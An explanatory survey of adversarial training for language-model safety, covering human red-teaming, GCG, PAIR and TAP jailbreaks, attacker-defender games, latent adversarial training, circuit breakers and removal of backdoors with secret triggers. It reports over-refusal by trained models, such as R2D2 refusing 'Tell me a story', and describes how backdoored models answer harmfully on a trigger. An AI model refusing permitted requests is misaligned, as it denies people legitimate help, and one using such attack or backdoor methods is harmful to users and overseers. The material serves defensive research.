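In early work, people wrote the attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 people to provoke its chatbots into harmful replies, which produced 38,961 attacks. At each turn, the attacker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic trained a preference model on these choices and used it to train chatbots by reinforcement learning. Larger chatbots trained this way were harder to attack, while size made little difference for models without this training. But about 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, so the data may miss attacks that other people would try.

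Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured how much effort an attack takes. They chose a deliberately simple task, continuing a story without injuring anyone. A model wrote the next sentence, and a classifier rejected it if it described an injury. They trained the classifier through three rounds of attacks: examples that contractors wrote, automatic paraphrases of those examples, and examples that contractors wrote with a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

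| How contractors searched | Average time to fool the original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Ordinary testing would not have shown this improvement. On about 100,000 new examples, 2,447 of which described injuries, the classifier missed two injuries both before and after adversarial training. When failures are this rare, measuring how long a person takes to find one is a better test than counting failures on random examples.

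Even the doubled attack time was less than an hour, which would not deter a determined attacker. In one researcher's ratings of only ten examples per classifier, the remaining failures seemed milder, often implying an injury instead of describing it. However, when the researchers attacked the classifiers themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had.

### Training against an automated search

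*HarmBench* (2024) introduced a standard set of harmful requests for comparing attacks and defences, and an adversarial training method called R2D2. R2D2 trains a model against GCG, an automated attack that uses the model's gradients to choose tokens that make a particular harmful reply more likely. Finding one attack prompt with GCG took about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor, even for a model with 7 billion parameters.

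To save time, R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and keeps improving them throughout training. At each step, it takes eight prompts from the pool, improves them slightly against the current model, and trains the model with

loss = −ln(1 − p(harmful reply | prompt)) − ln p(refusal | prompt) + ordinary training loss

The first term applies the unlikelihood loss to a whole reply, the second trains the model to give a refusal instead, and the third preserves general ability. R2D2 also replaces a fifth of the attacks in its pool every 50 steps so that they don't all become alike.

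The 500-step run took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours. A full search for eight new prompts at every step would have taken more than 1,300 processor-hours. The computation required is one reason other researchers attack a model's internal activity instead of its input text.

The table compares the model trained with R2D2 to Zephyr 7B, a similar model trained without it. For most requests, an attack counted as successful if a classifier judged that the model had done what was asked or clearly tried to. Requests for copyrighted text had a stricter test.

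| Attack | Used in training | Success against Zephyr | Success against R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoDAN | No | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | No | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| PAIR | No | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | No | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 worked very well against GCG, the attack it had trained on, but barely at all against TAP. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to rewrite the request in fluent English, and *HarmBench* attributes their success to how little they resemble GCG. That can't be the whole explanation, because human jailbreaks are also in ordinary English and R2D2 stopped most of them. Perhaps it stopped them because many human jailbreaks add text around a recognisable request, whereas PAIR and TAP change the request itself.

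The training also made the model refuse harmless questions. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) reports that the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions, or 5.4%, while Zephyr without this training refused none. R2D2's training included ordinary conversations but no systematic set of harmless prompts written to look like attacks.

### Learning to stop partway through an answer

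Most safety training teaches a model to refuse in its first few words. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, counted refusals by Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model under six kinds of attack. The model refused within the first five tokens 478 times and later only twice, so it almost never stopped once an attack had got it to begin a harmful answer.

Their method, decoupled refusal training, uses a harmful request together with both a safe and a harmful answer. The loss has two parts:

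loss = −ln p(safe answer | request, first k tokens of harmful answer) − Σ_t ln p("sorry" | request, harmful tokens before position t)

The first part cuts the harmful answer off at a random point and trains the model to continue with the safe answer. The second part trains the model to say "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer, so a 200-token answer trains it to stop at 200 points instead of one. The harmful tokens are used only as input, so the model is never trained to write them.

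The researchers trained models on harmful and safe answers to 3,000 requests, then tried six attacks and judged the responses by hand. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the attacks' average success rate was 70.6% after ordinary safety tuning and 8.8% with the new method. The researchers also applied the method to Meta's official chat version of the model, which already had extensive safety training.

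| Test of Meta's official 70-billion-parameter chat model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests hidden in computer code | 80.5% | 5.5% |
| Requests presented as text to complete | 90.0% | 5.5% |
| PAIR | 36.0% | 2.0% |
| Average over all six attacks | 34.9% | 2.2% |

The second part of the loss seems to matter for the harder attacks. On the base model, the best competing method let 73.0% of the attacks hidden in code succeed, compared with 21.5% for decoupled refusal training. One competing method also trained models to recover from a harmful opening, but did not train them to do so at every position.

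None of the six attacks was used in training, so the results are better evidence of generalisation than a test on familiar attacks would be. But the training used a fixed dataset, so it did not search for the model's new weaknesses after each update. The official chat model's average helpfulness score also fell from 89.3 to 87.0. That score covers maths, general knowledge and ordinary instructions, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model trained to say "sorry" at any point in a harmful answer might well interrupt a legitimate answer about poisons.

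### Training the attacker and defender together

More recent methods update the attacking model throughout training so that it keeps looking for weaknesses in the current defender. Liu and colleagues go further and have a single model play both roles in a method called Self-RedTeam. At its core is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

min over attacker, max over defender: average of r(prompt, answer)

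Here r is a reward model's score, which is negative for an unsafe answer and zero for a plain refusal. Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof is roughly that the defender can always score zero by refusing, so if any prompt led to an answer that scored below zero, at least one side could do better by changing its strategy.

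The proof assumes that the reward model judges safety correctly, and actual training doesn't reach an equilibrium. After training, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, still gave harmful answers to 37.2% of the attacks in one fixed test set, down from 74.2%. The success rate of an attack that unfolds over several messages fell only from 76% to 66%, perhaps because the attacker sent just one message in each training game.

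Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against using one model as both attacker and defender, and against making the game zero-sum. They point out that a model able to write attacks on request is already unsafe, so their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models. In a zero-sum game, the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, so it can win by making the defender write gibberish, which teaches nothing about safety. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting the defender to answer a harmful request or deflect a harmless one.

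In each round, the attacker rewrites a request in two ways and the defender writes two answers to each version. A judge model compares the answers and the attacks, and the attacker and defender both train on the resulting preference pairs with the DPO loss. For harmful requests, the judge prefers answers that offer safe, related information.

Paulus and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, two open chat models. The first five rows of the table give attack success rates, where lower is better. The last two rows give the share of suspicious-looking but harmless prompts that the model answered, where higher is better.

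| Test | Qwen | With Self-RedTeam | With AdvGame | Llama | With Self-RedTeam | With AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of HarmBench attacks | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| AdvGame's own attacker, ten tries | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% | 34.4% | 15.9% | 9.7% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% |
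| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | 82.4% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 75.6% | 88.0% |

AdvGame was not trained on PAIR, TAP or GCG. It still protected well against PAIR and TAP, which write readable prompts as its own attacker does, but less well against GCG, whose prompts are often unreadable. By contrast, R2D2 was trained on GCG and remained vulnerable to PAIR and TAP. In both cases, the defence was weakest against attacks unlike those in its training. Paulus and colleagues left out unreadable attacks because a perplexity filter can catch them, so a developer could combine AdvGame with such a filter.

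After training with AdvGame, the Llama model refused about 30% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, compared with about 1% before. Paulus and colleagues describe the loss of compliance as slight, which is accurate for Qwen but not for this result. On XSTest, however, the trained Llama model answered more harmless prompts than the original did. XSTest's harmless prompts are short questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process, while WildJailbreak's imitate the elaborate style of a jailbreak. The model may have learned to refuse prompts in that style even when the request is harmless.

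Adaptive attacks have broken many published defences that looked strong at first, so the result on the fixed list deserves less weight than the others. Rates from different papers are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded against the original Qwen model 30.5% of the time, while Paulus and colleagues found 45.0%.

### How much a changing attacker helps

Paulus and colleagues also trained a defender against an attacker that had learned only the required format and did not get better at attacking. HarmBench attacks succeeded against this defender 5.1% of the time, compared with 4.7% for a defender trained with the full method. On WildJailbreak, the rates were 16.6% and 8.5%. Other design choices had larger effects. Having the judge score each answer separately instead of comparing two raised the WildJailbreak rate to 30.8%, even though the training curves looked better.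 The defender had probably learned to exploit errors in the scores.

Liu and colleagues likewise found a moderate benefit from training against a changing attacker. WildJailbreak attacks on their 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 37.2% of the time after this training, compared with 50.5% after training against fixed attacks. On another set of jailbreaks, the two methods performed almost equally.

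A changing attacker can help only if it keeps finding different kinds of failure. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 86.3% of attacks against a fixed defender came to use the same tactic. When the defender also learned, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. But updating both sides may not be enough to keep attacks varied. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft first trained an attacker on single messages and longer conversations, then updated attacker and defender in turn. The defender's safety became competitive and it kept its general abilities, but the attacks tended to become less varied over time. They attribute this loss of variety to GRPO, their reinforcement learning method, which scores each attempt against others in the same group. Liu and colleagues used a different method, so the algorithm may explain the difference in results.

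Joint training also gives the developer a capable attacking model. With ten tries per request, AdvGame's attacker jailbroke the original Qwen model more often than PAIR or TAP did. The attacker is therefore useful for testing other models, but it would be dangerous if stolen, as would the second model in RePULSe.

### Training a separate classifier instead

The developer can leave the chatbot as it is and train a second model to block harmful text, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their story filter. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, apply this idea to chatbots. Language models write attacks and harmless prompts based on a list of forbidden and permitted content. Classifiers trained on these examples then screen the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

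Ganguli and colleagues' work allows a rough comparison of training and screening because they used the same preference model for both. In one version, they used it to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. In the other, the chatbot wrote 16 replies and the preference model picked the least harmful. Screening made the chatbot harder to attack than training did at every model size, but they noticed that the screened chatbot often stayed harmless by being evasive. Screening also takes more computation for each reply, while reinforcement learning takes more in advance.

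An output classifier checks the finished answer, so it doesn't have to predict from a disguised prompt what the answer will contain. The developer can also retrain it on new attacks without changing the chatbot, and can make it stricter by changing one threshold. Ziegler and colleagues set a very low threshold, rejecting any sentence that scored above about 0.2%. This blocked roughly a quarter of harmless sentences, but readers judged the stories to be about as good as before because the generator could try again after each rejection.

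That would work less well for a chatbot. A story can continue in many ways, but a person who asks for the safe dose of a medicine needs one particular answer, and if the classifier wrongly blocks it, trying again won't help. As with DIRECTOR, anyone who has the weights can also switch this protection off. If the chatbot had learned to refuse, they would have to retrain it or attack it in some other way.

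## Adversarial training on a model's internal representations

Searching for written attacks takes a lot of computation because words can't change gradually, so GCG tests about 500 candidate wordings at each step. In 2024, several groups tried searching within chat models' internal representations instead, which are numbers that can change by any amount.

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Each layer then turns these lists into new ones, the model's *activations*. A program can calculate how each number affects the probability of a harmful answer and adjust them all at once to raise that probability. The adjusted numbers usually match no real word, so nobody could type them as a prompt. Researchers train on them hoping that a model that stays safe despite such changes will also stay safe when a real prompt changes its activations in a similar way.

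The search needs a *perturbation limit*, ε, the maximum length of the change. Without this limit, the program could turn the request into an entirely different one or make the model produce nonsense.

### One training step

Each training example has a harmful request, a harmful answer and a safe answer. A typical step goes as follows:

1. Start with a change, δ, of zero for every token in the request.
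2. Calculate how each number affects ln p(harmful answer | request + δ), and move it slightly in the direction that raises this value.
3. If the change to a token is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Keep the change in place and adjust the model's weights to make the safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, ε is 0.05, and each move changes each number by 0.02. If raising the first number and lowering the second both make the harmful answer more likely, the change after two moves is (0.04, −0.04). Its length is about 0.057, which exceeds ε, so the program shrinks it to about (0.035, −0.035).

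### Attacks on embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, applied this procedure to embeddings. Their first method, CAT, uses the loss

loss = −ln p(safe | request + δ) + ln p(harmful | request + δ) − ln p(good answer | ordinary request)

with a weight on each term. Like gradient ascent, the second term has no natural stopping point, so they almost stop rewarding improvement past a cut-off.

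Their second method, CAPO, uses the preference objective IPO and needs no ordinary requests. Let h be the change in ln p(safe) minus the change in ln p(harmful), both measured from the original model's probabilities without the attack. Then

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

With β at 0.25, the loss is lowest when the gap h is 2. A wider gap raises the loss, which discourages the model from learning to refuse everything.

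Finding one attack took 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, the method that trains against GCG. Over a whole training run, the researchers estimate that CAPO needed 299 times fewer passes than R2D2, and their figures for CAT imply about 700 times fewer. The practical difference is probably smaller, because a graphics processor can run many of GCG's passes in parallel. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured a 36-fold reduction in processor-hours for a related method that also needed about 700 times fewer passes than R2D2.

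Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. An attack succeeded if a classifier judged the answer harmful. They also tried 40 harmless requests in the same style, such as "Tell me a story", and MT-Bench, which scores a chatbot's answers out of 10. Each cell gives the result before and after training.

| Model and method | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
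|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% | 8.14 → 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 97.5% → 90% | 8.14 → 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% | 5.76 → 4.64 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 100% → 100% | 5.76 → 4.58 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% | 6.74 → 5.81 |

Training on attacks made of numbers that no user could type protected models against GCG's written attacks. The training attacks seem to be responsible, because training Gemma with the CAPO loss but no attacks lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points. Protection against PAIR was much less consistent. Every model in the table also became a somewhat worse chatbot.

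The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests, a fault that standard benchmarks had not revealed. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied when asked politely, and it likewise refused some harmful requests until they were phrased politely. It had apparently learned to refuse commands phrased like those in its training data. The same base model trained with CAT answered nearly all the harmless requests, though it still refused about 70% as many exam questions as R2D2 did.

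### Attacks on activations

*Latent adversarial training* makes the change in a later layer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, argue that later layers represent concepts more abstractly. A plain request and the same request written into a play use different words, but if the model detects the same request in both, its activations should have something in common. One change to the activations might then have the same effect as many different wordings.

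The search can reach activations that no real input could produce. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the search can set off a failure without anyone finding the prompt that causes it. But training may also be wasted on failures that could never happen.

Their attack was untargeted, meaning it made the desired answer less likely without aiming for any particular bad one. In one test, they planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 25 poisoned examples for each, then trained the model on 10,000 good examples while attacking its activations. With one dataset, this weakened the backdoors more than attacking embeddings did, but with another it weakened the same backdoors less. Some training runs of both kinds strengthened the backdoors, as adversarial training did in *Sleeper Agents*.

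Sheshadri and colleagues instead used targeted attacks, which push the model towards a specific harmful answer. They changed the activations at four layers only for the tokens of the request. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4o judging whether attacks succeeded. The last column combines refusal training with attacks on both embeddings and activations.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training alone | Refusal training with internal attacks |
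|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Answer begun for the model | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of harmful answers, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Refusal training without any attacks accounts for most of the improvement in three of the four tests. In the fourth, PAIR, refusal training alone made the model slightly worse, and the internal attacks made it better. The true success rates may be even lower, because the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the answers the judge counted as successful attacks were false positives. They could still jailbreak the model by hand, for instance by presenting a request as a question about history.

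### Backdoors with unknown triggers

Latent adversarial training seems particularly suited to backdoors, because its search over internal representations might reproduce a trigger's effect without finding the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models that other researchers had backdoored during reinforcement learning. A secret word made each model answer harmfully. Sheshadri's team didn't use the word or any of the answers it produced, but they knew roughly what the backdoor did and had a separate collection of harmful text.

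Researchers trained five backdoored models with DPO to prefer harmless answers, both with and without attacks on the models' activations. The attack searched for a change to the activations that would make the model prefer the harmful answer, which amounts to swapping the labels on the preference pair. A reward model then scored the answers to prompts containing the backdoor trigger, giving safer answers higher scores. In one model, the average score was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary DPO and 2.7 after DPO with attacks. In another, ordinary DPO made the backdoor stronger. DPO with attacks greatly weakened the backdoor in all five models, and MMLU scores fell by less than one point relative to ordinary DPO.

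Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this solves the problem described in *Sleeper Agents*, but their results don't fully support this. They didn't test the models from that study, and traces of the backdoor seem to have remained in their own. In one of the five models, answers to triggered prompts still averaged 0.0 after training, compared with 3.9 for ordinary prompts. The defence also requires examples of the right kind of harm, so a collection of harmful answers might not help against the terminal agent's backdoor, whose malicious command looked like a routine step.

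### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, also work on activations but don't search for attacks, so their method is not adversarial training in the strict sense. They reason that attacks vary endlessly, but all must make the model produce harmful text. If the model can't sustain the activations that go with such text, the method of attack shouldn't matter.

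Their technique, *representation rerouting*, uses a fixed collection of harmful text and another of ordinary text. A frozen copy of the model supplies the original activations for both. On harmful text, the loss is

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(original activations, new activations))

Suppose the original activations are (1, 0). New activations of (0.8, 0.6) give a rerouting loss of 0.8. Activations of (0, 1) are at right angles to the originals and give a loss of zero, so the rerouting loss stops changing them. On ordinary text, a second loss measures the distance between the original and new activations, and minimising it preserves the model's other behaviour. During training, the weight on the rerouting loss falls by half, while the weight on the second loss rises from zero to match it.

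A chat model that already refuses harmful requests may not produce harmful activations when it reads one. Zou and colleagues therefore left the request out of some examples and kept only the harmful answer. They also added refusals to the ordinary text so that the model would keep its ability to refuse.

Training took 150 steps and 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers measured the attack success rate with the HarmBench classifier and averaged it over nine attacks and a test with no attack. The average fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. R2D2 averaged 31.7%. MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.1 point. Over-refusal rose, with the Llama model refusing 6.2% of 500 harmless requests from real users, up from 2.2%.

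The method also worked on agents. When the researchers forced the Llama model to begin its reply with the name of a tool, it made harmful tool calls in 82% of cases before training and 14% afterwards. But models trained on one narrow category of harm, such as cybercrime, were less well protected against other categories than models trained on a broad category.

### Whether the early results held up

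Zou and colleagues tested the two models against an attack on embeddings with no perturbation limit, which succeeded 15.7% and 9.6% of the time. These rates were surprisingly low, because such attacks nearly always succeed in other fields. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the test with a better search and raised the rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. When they also generated 20 answers during each attack and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful, both rates reached 100%. Schwinn had worked on CAT, a competing method, but the test used the published models and the original judge.

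That attack requires access to the model's embeddings, so it matters mainly for models whose weights are public. Undefended models also failed every time, so circuit breakers gave no lasting protection against an attacker with this access. CAT's developers also found that attacks with no limit broke all their models.

Attackers who could only write prompts had mixed success. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a program that generates meaningless strings of text to add to a request. With 200 tries per request, it got past circuit breakers on only 10 of 520 requests. However, this was not an adaptive attack, because the program had learned its strings from the undefended model.

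Attacks spread over a conversation were far more effective. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested ten harmful goals with an automated attack that works gradually toward each goal over several messages. The attack succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against the Llama model with circuit breakers, only slightly less often than against the original model. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single messages, but people use chatbots in conversations.

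O'Brien and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking, but that the method did better against attacks on activations. When combined with latent adversarial training, circuit breaking resisted these attacks better than data filtering did on multiple-choice questions, but filtering did better when the models assessed each answer without seeing the alternatives. Sheshadri and colleagues used latent attacks to strengthen unlearning, then retrained the models repeatedly on two examples of the unwanted material. The retraining closed 59.9% of the gap to the original model's performance, compared with 74.7% after unlearning without latent attacks.

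### Does internal robustness protect against real prompts?

If a model were safe under every internal change within the limit, it would be safe against any prompt whose effect stayed within that limit. This training doesn't guarantee safety in practice, because the search finds a damaging change but not necessarily the worst one, and a real prompt may have an effect outside the limit.

The second reason may explain CAT's uneven results against PAIR. CAT changes the embeddings of a request slightly, while PAIR rewrites the request in different words, whose embeddings are far from the originals. Attacking later layers might help if the model's representations of the two wordings are more similar there. But a long conversation could still put the model in a state that no small change to a single request would produce.

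Measurements give the premise some support. Xhonneux and colleagues compared several versions of Gemma and found a correlation of 0.99 between their losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, although the reported p-value implies only four models. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) provides broader evidence. The success of attacks on embeddings and activations predicted the success of held-out written attacks, and tampering attacks in general helped predict the results of private attacks from the UK's AI Security Institute. Internal attacks are therefore useful for testing, but training against them may not improve resistance to written attacks by the same amount, because it can fix the measured weakness and leave others.

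*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why training on embeddings might protect against adversarial prompts. It analyses a highly simplified model whose inputs are lists of numbers. An attacker can alter the last few examples in the input, much as GCG adds text to the end of a request. But these inputs can change gradually, so the theory doesn't address the main reason for doubting that the protection would carry over to prompts, which is that text is made of discrete words.

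The premise is hard to test directly because searching over text cannot prove that a prompt is the worst one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes latent adversarial training as a more general method than training on inputs, but acknowledges this difficulty. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that researchers now test most jailbreak defences only on fixed collections of old attacks.

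### Later methods and larger models

More recent work has returned to training on written attacks. *MixAT* (2025) combines them with changes to embeddings and reports that this protects against a wider range of attacks than either kind alone. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), MixAT takes about as long to run as CAT and CAPO. These results suggest that internal attacks, which take little compute, work better as a supplement to written attacks than as a replacement for them.

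Other researchers have tried to use less data and do less damage to the model's ordinary abilities. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) says that latent adversarial training needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. Its method uses statements about personality instead of harmful requests. The attack pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and training teaches the model to keep to the better answer (*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, 2026). *Latent Personality Alignment* claims comparable robustness with a thousandth of the data. If this is correct, a developer could do this training without collecting any harmful text, though the model would get no practice in recognising particular dangers.

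There is still little evidence on how these methods perform on larger models. The three original methods were all tested on language models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. *MixAT* reports that its method scales to large models. A company would also need to know how adversarial training on internal representations affects long conversations and tool use, where the early tests were weakest or missing.

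### Image generators

A developer can combine adversarial training with concept erasure in much the same way. During training, the developer can use a search like Pham and colleagues' to find embeddings that bring the erased concept back, then train the generator to avoid the concept even when given those embeddings. Repeating the search after each update should reveal other embeddings that bring the concept back.

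This training is likely to make a generator worse at related pictures. For example, a generator trained to resist every input that might produce nudity could get worse at drawing swimmers or classical statues, so the training also needs ordinary prompts on neighbouring subjects. The search covers only inputs, so it doesn't prepare a generator for changes to its weights, such as the fine-tuning that Suriyakumar and colleagues tested.
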